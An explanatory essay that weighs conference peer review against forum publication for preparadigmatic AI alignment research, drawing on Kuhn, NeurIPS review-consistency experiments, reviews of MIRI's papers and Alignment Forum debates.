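# Preparadigmatic alignment research and the case for forums over peer review

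## How conferences and forums publish research, and what "preparadigmatic" means

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, including future systems far more capable than present ones. Some of this work is empirical, with researchers testing claims by experiment on existing systems. For example, a team might train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, then count how often the model agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. Other researchers do conceptual work, looking for the right definitions, framings and arguments, usually without running experiments. An example is the theory of agency, roughly the question of what it is for a system to have goals and act on them. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, the independent researcher John Wentworth (2021) describes approaching it with ideas from economics, systems biology and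 statistical mechanics.

Researchers commonly share such work in two ways. At a machine learning conference, selected experts assess a paper before the organizers decide whether to publish it (pre-publication peer review). On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, authors publish immediately, and readers criticize and rate the work afterwards (post-publication review). Wentworth publishes most of his research on the forums. Some researchers who do this defend the choice by calling alignment "preparadigmatic", a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science.

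### Kuhn on science before and after a paradigm

Kuhn (1962) observes in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, that scientists in a mature field seldom argue about fundamentals because they all learned the field from the same concrete achievements, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Lavoisier's *Chemistry*. Kuhn calls such an achievement a paradigm. It has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and unfinished enough to leave them problems to solve. He calls solving those problems normal science. Much of it is what he describes as mopping up, such as measuring a constant more exactly or bringing theory and observation into closer agreement. Kuhn thinks this narrow focus is useful because it pushes scientists to study nature in more detail than they otherwise would. The drawback he mentions is that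 normal scientists do not aim to invent new theories and are "often intolerant of those invented by others".

Kuhn's example of a field without a paradigm is optics before Newton, when no single view of light was generally accepted. One school thought light was particles coming off material bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still another explained it by an interaction between the medium and something the eye gave off. Each school built its case on the phenomena it could explain best, and patched its theory or postponed the question where it did badly. Because a writer on optics could not assume any shared beliefs, he "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". He was fairly free to choose his experiments, since there was no standard set of methods to use or phenomena to explain, and he often wrote as much against the other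 schools as about nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but he judges the net result to have been "something less than science".

A field in this state is preparadigmatic (Kuhn writes "pre-paradigm"). In his account, a field usually leaves this state when one of the competing schools wins. The study of electricity left it some time between 1740 and 1780, after Benjamin Franklin's theory had explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. To win, the theory only had to look better than its competitors, and it left some known cases of repulsion unexplained.

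Kuhn links the change to the way scientists publish. Without a paradigm, an author has to start from first principles and justify every concept. Once a field has one, textbooks do that job, and researchers can begin where the textbook ends. Books that any interested person could read, like Franklin's on electricity or Darwin's *Origin of Species*, then give way to "brief articles addressed only to professional colleagues". Specialist journals and societies usually appear at about the same time. Kuhn describes a historical pattern, drawn mostly from the physical sciences, and gives no advice on where a young field ought to publish.

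### A paper at a machine learning conference

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three best known are all very large: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions to the main track rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. The conference accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or 24.5%, with the help of 20,518 reviewers. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and 5,355 acceptances. That is 27.4% of all submissions, but 39% of the papers that reached a decision, because about 5,000 others were withdrawn.

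The NeurIPS 2026 call for papers, for example, set deadlines of May 4 for abstracts and May 6 for full papers. The main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages and requires authors to remove their names, because authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's identities. Authors also fill in a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. They may post the paper as a preprint, usually on the server arXiv, before the conference makes its decision. Acceptance therefore means that the conference vouches for a paper, which anyone may have read months earlier.

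Reviewers "bid" on the submissions they would like to read, and a matching system uses the bids to assign papers. In 2025 the chairs gave the bids less weight because they had evidence that some reviewers were colluding with authors. Reviews for 2026 were due between May 29 and June 25, according to the timetable NeurIPS (2026) published for its evaluations and datasets track, which follows the same schedule.

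Each reviewer scores the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026) spell these out as questions:

- Quality: "Are claims well supported (e.g., by theoretical analysis or experimental results)?"
- Clarity: a superbly written paper has "enough information for an expert reader to reproduce its results".
- Significance: are other people "likely to use the ideas or build on them"?
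- Originality: does the paper offer new "tasks, problem framings, metrics, or methods", or fresh insight into existing ones?

Reviewers then give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence. The descriptions of the overall scores heavily emphasize testing. A 5 ("accept") calls for good-to-excellent evaluation and reproducibility, and limited evaluation is the handbook's usual example of a reason to give a technically solid paper a lower score.

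In 2026 authors also choose a contribution type when they submit, which changes how reviewers should read the criteria. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type later. A "Theory" paper needs no experiments. "Concept & Feasibility" is for highly novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper. These papers must still support every claim strongly, with some combination of empirical, analytical and conceptual argument, and NeurIPS sets a high bar for their significance and originality.

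A more senior researcher, the area chair, handles the paper from there. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program". Starting in 2026, the area chair also writes a short assessment before the authors reply, telling them which objections matter most. The handbook asks area chairs to correct for bias at this point, and concedes that unfashionable subjects often do not get fair treatment.

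Authors then write a rebuttal, answering each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but may not revise the paper. Authors, reviewers and the area chair discuss the answers, and then the reviewers and area chair continue without the authors. The area chair settles on a decision with a senior area chair, who compares standards across many papers. An area chair may overrule unanimous reviewers, but must write a justification as thorough as a full review. Authors heard the result on September 24, twenty weeks after the deadline. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to make the reviews of rejected papers public.

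Growth has strained conference peer review. The NeurIPS chairs wrote in 2025 that they had to recruit many first-time area chairs, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed critical in private. ICLR had a worse year. It ran two detectors on its 76,139 reviews to find those written entirely by a language model, and sent the flagged reviews to the area chairs. Midway through the discussion period, someone scraped and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, the organizers restored all scores to their pre-rebuttal values and assigned every paper a new area chair.

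### How consistent the decisions are

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the test they ran as program chairs in 2014. They had two separate committees review the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions and accepted each paper that either committee chose.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale at NeurIPS 2021. They duplicated a random tenth of the submissions, assigned each duplicated paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split them at random between the two copies. The committees did not know a second copy existed. After some papers dropped out before the first reviews, 882 duplicated papers remained.

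| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on accept or reject | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if both had accepted at random at the same rate | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Two committees can disagree on only 23% of submissions and still choose programs that differ by half, because most submissions are rejected and the committees agree on many of those rejections. In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers and both rejected 462. They split on 203, and authors withdrew the remaining 118. Many of the splits were close calls. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if a split counts as consistent when the area chair had marked the decision as one that could go either way. The committees agreed less on the oral and spotlight categories,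 the conference's highest honors, for which they picked 29 and 25 papers with only three in common.

The duplicate design measures how much a decision depends on which reviewers a paper happens to get, but it cannot detect a prejudice that both committees share. If reviewers in general disliked some kind of paper, both committees would reject such papers, and the process would look more consistent.

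No one has since repeated the experiment on that scale, so newer figures are estimates. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang fitted a statistical model to separate the variation in scores due to the papers from the variation due to the reviewers. Paper quality accounted for 38–58% of the variation, depending on the year. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper and turned their scores into decisions with a rule fitted to the real decisions. The committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. These estimates may be low, because the method gave 21.9% for four reviewers per paper, while the rate in the 2021 experiment was 26.6%, excluding withdrawn papers.

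*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a cruder measure of reviewer agreement, based on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Given two papers from the same conference, independent reviewers ranked them the same way 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Different people scored the two papers in each pair, so some of the disagreement probably comes from some reviewers being stricter than others, rather than from different views of the work.

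### A post on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum opened on October 29, 2018, after a trial version that July. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) presented it as a hub for technical alignment research, built by the team behind the relaunched LessWrong. One of the team's main aims was to make it easier for newcomers to start in the field. According to the history on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the new site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. Shortly before its third birthday, the AI Alignment Forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by several hundred researchers, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*.

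Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. It started with 50 to 100 members, mostly researchers at organizations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their collaborators. The founders meant the membership to grow slowly. Everyone else starts on LessWrong, where anyone can register. Members' posts appear on both sites, and members and moderators can add good LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum.

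A forum post has no deadline or page limit, and nobody assigns it to a reviewer. The author publishes it, normally under a name that readers can see. Readers then vote it up or down, and votes from users who have earned more karma count for more. The post's score, also called karma, affects how prominently the site displays it. Readers can criticize the post in public comments, but it may receive no criticism. Wentworth warns newcomers that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, and advises writing to those researchers directly.

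For example, after Wentworth posted his own guide to independent research on LessWrong in 2021, a reader called Steve commented with a very different way into the field from the one Wentworth recommends, and Wentworth quoted the comment in the body of the post. A conference author could not have made such a change during the rebuttal phase. Other authors began to cite the guide, including the organizers of Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research, who announced their program in April 2022.

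The yearly LessWrong Review is the nearest thing to a formal verdict on a post. Users return to posts at least a year old, nominate those they still find valuable, review them and vote. The results for 2021 came out on February 1, 2023, and included a link to Wentworth's guide. The Refine announcement had cited the guide more than nine months earlier.

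## The argument that conference review screens out conceptual work

The argument against conference review of alignment research has five premises:

1. Alignment researchers do not yet agree on how to frame their problems.
2. Conference reviewers judge papers by agreed problems, methods and benchmarks.
3. Papers that propose a new framing therefore get poor reviews.
4. Researchers who need publications move to problems on which success is easy to show.
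5. The field therefore loses the work it most needs.

Different people make different parts of this argument. Wentworth argues that the framings are missing and that easy problems are crowding out important ones, but he does not blame reviewers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects reviewers to undervalue good work, but his reason has little to do with Kuhn.

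### The missing framings

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth writes that "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems", partly because alignment researchers want to solve a problem before it happens, on technology that nobody has invented yet. Finding the right paradigm is therefore part of the job, and he thinks newcomers are useful because they aren't committed to existing agendas.

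Wentworth thinks an author who cannot assume a shared framing has to explain why a problem matters, why the chosen tools look promising and what success would look like. Much of that will rest on intuition, so he advises authors to trace where their intuitions came from, without formalizing everything or researching every claim in depth. A paper written that way would probably score badly at NeurIPS, where reviewers ask whether theory or experiments support the claims. Wentworth himself never mentions peer review. He recommends LessWrong because its developers built the current version largely for this kind of discussion.

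A commenter on the LessWrong post *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* comes closer to the second premise. The post complains that newcomers to MIRI's kind of theoretical work have no equivalent to submitting a paper, which would bring them credibility and expert feedback. The commenter replied that the field has no shared standards for evaluating work, and that any standards people picked would probably be wrong. Most people doing this research think most of the others "are going about it all wrong", so the credibility of "something paper-like would likely be fake". This goes further than premise 2, because if nobody knows the right standards, a panel of alignment researchers or the readers who vote on a forum could not review the work reliably either.

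Kuhn's history also fits poorly with the advice that follows from premise 1. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, then concludes that explaining one's frames to other researchers is a necessary step toward a paradigm. But Kuhn's electricians came to agree on Franklin's theory because it explained the Leyden jar, not because they had explained their frames to each other. That suggests a different strategy for researchers in a preparadigmatic field, which is to use their own framing to solve a problem that rival schools also consider important. Peer reviewers would have less trouble with such a result than with a description of the framing alone. Wentworth could fairly answer that someone has to develop the framing first.

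A reviewer may also reject a supposedly new framing because they have seen it before. Adam Shimi, one of the organizers of the Refine incubator, wanted the field to try more varied approaches, but Wentworth's guide quotes his warning that most people who look for an untried direction pick "the most obvious direction which everyone else has tried". Wentworth suggests drawing on knowledge that other alignment researchers lack, such as evolutionary biology or user interface design.

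Premise 1 describes less of the field than it did in 2021. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth reports "some degree of paradigm formation", though he thinks it has formed around the wrong problems. The premise now fits conceptual research better than alignment research as a whole. Premise 2 is also only partly true. NeurIPS puts heavy weight on evaluation, but its criteria and contribution types leave some room for new framings. Acceptance rates for "Concept & Feasibility" papers would test the argument better than individual cases.

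### A decision theory paper at a philosophy journal

One case comes from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. According to causal decision theory, the most popular account, an agent should compare the consequences that each available act would have. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, proposed functional decision theory instead. Under their theory, an agent should consider what would happen if its decision procedure recommended each act, given that other people may have predicted the recommendation.

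The two theories give different answers to a puzzle with two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. If you can see the million, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because you then get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the right box, because people whose decision procedure is to take both usually find the right box empty.

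The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his complaints. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls some of the theory's recommendations "insane". In one example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. Under the theory, you should not pay, since blackmailers tend to leave known refusers alone. Schwarz answers that the blackmailer has already chosen you, so refusing no longer brings that advantage. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. He did not hold the disagreement against the paper, writing, "I'm rarely convinced by arguments I read in published papers".

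His stated standards are that a paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this one met only the first. Among his complaints:

- The authors switch between two definitions of an act's value. Sometimes they ask what would happen if the agent performed the act, and sometimes what would happen if the theory recommended it.
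- The theory requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, including that the right box is empty and that it contains a million. The authors offer no method for avoiding this.
- They claim that a theorem supporting causal decision theory carries over to their own, but their theory appears to violate some of the theorem's conditions.
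- They do not mention similar theories by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and they misdescribe the theories they criticize.

Most of these are ordinary faults that the authors could have fixed without giving up their framing, and Schwarz suggested a clearer way to state the theory. The complaint about impossible suppositions is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares had themselves flagged this as the main open question. New theories often leave a central concept unfinished, so a referee who insists on the details will be harder on them than on theories whose supporters have had decades to fill the gaps. This complaint is the best evidence in the case for premise 3, that new framings get poor reviews.

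The two sides also disagree about how to measure success. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their agents do better than others across "fair" problems. Schwarz replies that this holds only on a definition of fairness tailored to their theory. He agrees that someone building a purely selfish agent for a world like ours might do well to use functional decision theory, but says this does not make the theory's recommendations rational. He would rather build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about other people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes a similar impasse, and reports that many people think the LessWrong approach has a different aim from academic decision theory. The two sides lack a shared standard, much as the commenter on LessWrong said.

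Still, the referee, Schwarz, recommended that the journal consider another version after major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because the authors had already revised it once and serious problems remained. Schwarz says that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, and denies that the paper was rejected because its authors were outsiders. Referees are not neutral about their own motives, but his specific complaints make his account believable.

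Another paper on the same theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), was published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, which philosophers had once voted the second-best journal in their field, according to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019). The paper presented functional decision theory as "novel" and offered new counterexamples to its two main rivals, so reviewers at a very selective journal were willing to publish that framing. The comparison is imperfect because the accepted paper had a different coauthor and different arguments, and one acceptance and one rejection could easily reflect the choice of referees.

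The authors had also made the theory easier to accept. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) explains that functional decision theory "makes fewer philosophical commitments" than one of MIRI's earlier theories and is easier to communicate. MIRI's researchers tended to hold other views that were further from mainstream decision theory. Reviewers therefore saw a relatively mild version of MIRI's position, and even that was not accepted until 32 months after MIRI announced the paper. Researchers with more radical proposals could reasonably expect more difficulty.

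Philosophy journals do not ask for benchmarks, so this case provides little evidence about premise 2 or about machine learning reviewers. The reviewers in the next case were computer scientists.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI's papers

In 2016, while deciding how much money to give MIRI, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found the institute's work hard to assess, partly because few people had the right background. The research, called agent foundations, is an attempt to develop a theory of how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think and choose. MIRI submitted five results it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had seven computer science professors and a graduate student review papers externally, and asked four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) for internal reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent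 about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

Outside reviewers assessed the work's arguments, novelty, difficulty and significance for the theory of reasoning, but only the advisers had to say whether it would reduce risks from AI. Before the reviews came in, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted what the reviewers would say. His forecasts appear in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). The reviews of three papers appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

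| Paper and subject | Soares's forecast for outside reviews: good / "meh" / bad | Outside reviewers' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL": a theorem prover that can reason about its own proofs | 10% / 65% / 25% | An important milestone that about 20 people in the world had the background to attempt immediately (one reviewer) |
| "Inductive Coherence": assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | 20% / 60% / 20% | Apparently sound, but not very interesting (two reviewers) |
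| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays": predicting outcomes that arrive after longer and longer delays | 8% / 57% / 35% | Insufficiently rigorous proofs and a small or impractical result (two reviewers) |

Some of the criticism was about framing. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" said the theorems seemed correct but did not see why the authors cared about these particular properties, and objected that the algorithm's running time grows double-exponentially. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. No computer can carry out the existing ideals of inductive reasoning, so he counted even an impractically slow algorithm as progress. A reviewer of the paper on delays asked why the authors had not used a standard forecasting method. Soares pointed to an example in the paper that was constructed to show that the method fails. Both reviewers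 judged the papers by the usual goals of their own subfields, as premise 3 predicts.

Reviewers also criticized the work itself. The same reviewer of the paper on delays found gaps in the proof of its main theorem but thought the authors could probably repair it. The reviewer also said they had missed or misdescribed earlier results. Soares had told Open Philanthropy he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. He then conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. The paper's other outside reviewer wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares called that review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it.

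The strongest doubts about whether the research was worth doing came from Open Philanthropy's own advisers. One thought the theorem-proving paper was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, yet felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". Open Philanthropy reports that its advisers generally did not consider the agenda's problems crucial, and strongly agreed that solving them was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. These advisers had thought about AI safety and rejected MIRI's framing on its merits, and the argument against conference review does not describe that kind of rejection. Familiarity may still have mattered, since Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

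Yudkowsky had explained beforehand why good work might not impress reviewers, in an email that Soares published alongside his comments. He thinks progress in AI safety mainly looks like greater conceptual clarity. For example, researchers go from joking about the danger of holding an AI's off switch to recognizing that making the AI indifferent to whether anyone uses the switch is an open problem. He thinks the techniques that eventually work will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who has not struggled with the problem for five years will think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He takes difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI is still confused about a subject. The published excerpts do not mention paradigms, and the complaint would also apply in a mature field, where reviewers can still mistake difficulty for value.

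The reviews fit Yudkowsky's prediction quite well. The most technically demanding paper got the most praise, and a reviewer dismissed another as a day or two's work. But reviewers would also dismiss a paper that way if its ideas were trivial. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is right, the reviews are weak evidence against MIRI and equally weak evidence that reviewers overlook good conceptual work.

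Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" and compared the total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000, having considered $1.5 million a year for two years. The next year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's "logical induction" result by a highly regarded machine learning researcher. Another was that Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the area, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement. It was still skeptical of the research, based on the balance of its advisers' opinions.

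Logical induction grew out of the two papers that outside reviewers liked least. Soares said that neither was especially compelling alone. One gave a way to respect logical relationships between statements and the other a way to learn from statistical patterns, and MIRI found the more general theory while trying to combine the two methods. Reviewers who assess papers one at a time can easily miss that kind of value, which supports premise 3 better than any of the individual complaints. However, an expert from the mainstream field recognized the finished result within about a year.

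### Whether easy problems crowd out important ones

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explains premises 4 and 5 through the choices of researchers and funders, not reviewers. He imagines two new researchers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check. After a few months she realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on whatever is easy. Wentworth compares them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there.

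He adds several other causes. Newcomers flinch from hard problems when they see no way to start. A company racing to build advanced AI will prefer safety thinkers whose views are easiest to reconcile with racing. Above all, he blames recruitment through effective altruism student groups, because he thinks the central problems need roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist.

None of these causes would disappear if researchers stopped submitting to conferences. Bob could post everything on the Alignment Forum and still outlast Alice, because funders can see his results. Wentworth's claim about tangible outputs is more plausible than premise 4, which is specifically about publications, but it gives much less reason to avoid peer review.

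Premise 5 also needs an argument that Wentworth deliberately leaves out. He acknowledges that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones, but he assumes they are not, links to other posts, and says that answering every researcher's defense would take hundreds of pages. He also says that people who flinch from a hard problem will always find a rationalization. That makes it difficult for anyone to show that they chose an easier problem for a good reason, such as the chance to learn from an experiment that their idea was wrong. Conceptual researchers have fewer such chances, so tangible results are worth more than Wentworth implies with his story about Bob.

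Wentworth wants physicists to form a community mostly separate from the present field, with more dedicated venues. His model for this is ILIAD, a theory conference, so he evidently doesn't object to conferences in general. Another commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* doubts that the existing forum suits new framings. The commenter says that MIRI-style work there almost entirely finds fault with other people's paradigms rather than proposing useful new ones, because social media dynamics reward fault-finding more. The commenter publishes mainly on arXiv and cross-posts some work to the forum, hoping to counterbalance this.

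## How forums sort research, and where the sorting fails

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, argued on LessWrong in 2017 that a forum's readers are better than referees at finding good work. Dai was answering people who defended peer review as a way to save time. Without it, they said, cranks and people repeating refuted ideas would overwhelm researchers. Dai thought forum readers could spot such posts without much effort, and described how:

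1. Specialists see all the unfiltered work in their own field, which they can judge easily.
2. If one of them finds a post promising, that person comments on it and draws in others.
3. Everyone else uses the votes and comments to decide whether to read it.
4. Comments are public, so people who make careless ones damage their own reputations.

The second step is the main advantage over a conference, where a few assigned reviewers decide whether to accept a paper. If an unusual idea appeals to only one specialist in twenty, NeurIPS probably won't assign the paper to one who likes it, but on a forum such a specialist can find it. The same step lets one mistaken enthusiast promote a bad post, and other readers then have to notice the mistake. So Dai's mechanism is better for finding promising work than for checking it.

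Dai's evidence was personal experience. Dai said the method had worked "reasonably well" on LessWrong, and that updateless decision theory would probably not have existed without the motivation and feedback that LessWrong and two older mailing lists provided.

### The academic case for publishing first

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, the philosophers of science Heesen and Bright (2021) reach a similar conclusion about science as a whole. They propose that scientists put their work online whenever they think it is ready and revise it as comments come in. Journals would then use peer review to pick the best of what is already public. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this.

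They judge abolishing peer review before publication by whether it would help scientists produce knowledge efficiently. One clear benefit is speed, because other researchers can't build on a result while referees are reviewing it, and may waste time duplicating it. Scientists could also spend the hours they now use for reviewing on research. They expect little or no change in other areas, such as detecting fraud and sorting papers by merit, and conclude that each factor is either neutral or favors abolition.

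However, "neutral" includes questions on which there is too little evidence, such as whether unknown scientists would lose readers without anonymous review at prestigious journals. If they would, the conclusion might not hold, and Heesen and Bright say that it is quite uncertain. The gain in speed would also be smaller in machine learning, where authors can already post preprints.

Their proposal keeps expert review but moves it to after publication. Most forum posts never get that kind of review, so the proposal is not quite a defense of forums either.

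### What Dai's critics said

An academic replied to Dai that spotting cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up trying, and that he had given up trying on LessWrong too. Dai suggested that busy academics read only posts with many votes or praise from people they trust. That would save them time but move them from step 1 to step 3. The forum would then depend on specialists with time to spare, who may not be the best judges.

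Another commenter had published an article that two anonymous reviewers greatly improved by finding important flaws. Each reviewer had to answer a questionnaire and write a couple of pages. If the commenter had posted the article without review, the same people might have ignored it. Dai's fourth step doesn't address this problem, because critics can lose some reputation for careless public comments but not for staying silent.

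A third commenter, who ranked near the top of LessWrong by karma, admitted to wanting status in return for ideas and found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. Dai agreed that status was a significant motive, but worried that importing academia's rewards would also bring in its bad incentives. Funders can count papers and citations more easily than they can tell whether a paper did any good. Dai also doubted that funders should base grants on forum discussions, which probably work partly because no money depends on them. He preferred a mix of institutions with different faults, so that they would not all miss the same things.

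In *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, Michael Cohen, then a PhD student working on AI safety, argues that forum comments and votes do not amount to peer review. He says commenters often aren't experts, and they can't stop publication, so authors take their objections less seriously. If a dispute is still unresolved after six replies, the post stays up and nobody reads the dispute. Cohen admits he doesn't know which of these differences matter. His main argument is that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review, so a small community should not expect to design something better.

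He also describes his own paper from a leading AI theory conference. It proves that a certain kind of agent, with one parameter set high enough, will not aim to kill everyone and will still reach at least human-level intelligence. The Alignment Forum post about it had 22 upvotes and one comment. Cohen concedes that this sounds like a personal grievance, and the most upvoted comment on his essay disputes part of the account. Forum readers may have overlooked an important theorem or decided that it mattered less than Cohen thought. They didn't have to give a reason, whereas conference reviewers have to explain in writing why they reject a paper.

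### Asking for a hostile review

Wentworth suggested in February 2021 that forum readers should tolerate incomplete ideas and missing details by default, because much of the work on the forums is exploratory. But an author who is confident of a claim and wants people to try hard to refute it should be able to say "come at me bro", and readers should give more credence to posts that survive.

Wentworth listed five of his own posts for this kind of review. In one he claims to capture all the key pieces of what "abstraction" means. In another he argues that any alignment scheme that relies on people asking an AI the right questions is either very limited or unsafe. He would accept objections to a claim's framing or usefulness as well as to its proofs, which makes the test demanding. Because the author decides when an idea is ready, this approach also answers some of the worry that review kills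 ideas too early. But authors who are wrong and don't suspect it have little reason to ask for a review.

Wentworth was replying to *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (Shimi, 2021), which asked for posts to review and announced that Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review Alignment Forum posts in depth. Shimi had a role in Refine and an interest in varied approaches, and he also wanted more peer review. He wrote that good reviews can improve research dramatically, give it some prestige and help people navigate a field. He told Wentworth that he had in mind a process authors could request for more polished work, with a tag for posts that had passed peer review.

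The three wanted to write reviews of alignment research to learn what a good one looks like, and eventually to draft guidelines for an official process. LessWrong staff supported the project but did not run it. The replies to Shimi's request show how unevenly forums distribute attention. One author had never received feedback on a post he still found interesting. Another had summarized a published paper and could not tell whether readers disagreed with it, found it obvious or had some other reason for ignoring it. Collman also wanted to review broad research agendas, but he had a worry similar to the complaint about conferences, that reviews would put too much pressure on authors to choose paths that are "clear and simply justified".

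### The first review

The project began with "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about when transformative AI might arrive. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much more computing power people would need to build such an AI with 2020 knowledge. Cotra put a 50% chance on 12 OOMs or fewer being enough. Kokotajlo described several systems that people could build with that much computing power, and argued that the chance should be higher. He calculated that someone who raised it to 80% but otherwise kept Cotra's distribution should expect transformative AI by about the late 2030s.

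*Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (Shimi, Collman and Perret, 2021) summarized the post, assessed it on its own terms, considered its relevance to the field and suggested follow-up work. The reviewers found the scenarios worrying, but thought too much of the supporting argument was in the references. Their main objection was that the post assumed, without defending it, that people would soon get a trillion times more computing power. They said they had not studied Cotra's report in full.

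Kokotajlo thanked them and replied that the post did not assume this, and that he did not believe it. He was using an imaginary case to learn about realistic ones. If 12 orders of magnitude would very probably be enough, then the chance that 6 would be enough should go up as well. Shimi conceded that he had misread a key sentence. Kokotajlo had written that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain mark, and Shimi had read this as "at" the mark.

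Shimi still thought there was a gap in the argument. If someone shows how to make a thing for a trillion dollars, he asked, why should anyone become more confident of making it for a million? Kokotajlo answered that when evidence rules out some possibilities, their probability should be spread over all the others in proportion. Collman then showed with two coins that this does not always work:

- You score 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if it lands tails and the second lands heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%.
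- You learn that the second coin landed heads, which rules out a score of 3.
- Spreading the lost 25% in proportion would give 67% for a score of 1 and 33% for a score of 2. The right answer is 50% each, because the second coin says nothing about the first.

Likewise, evidence that 12 OOMs would be enough might do little to show whether 3 would be. Kokotajlo accepted that the update depends on a person's other beliefs. But he argued that the case for 12 OOMs was almost as strong for 11, and only slightly weaker again for 10, so the probability should still shift toward smaller amounts.

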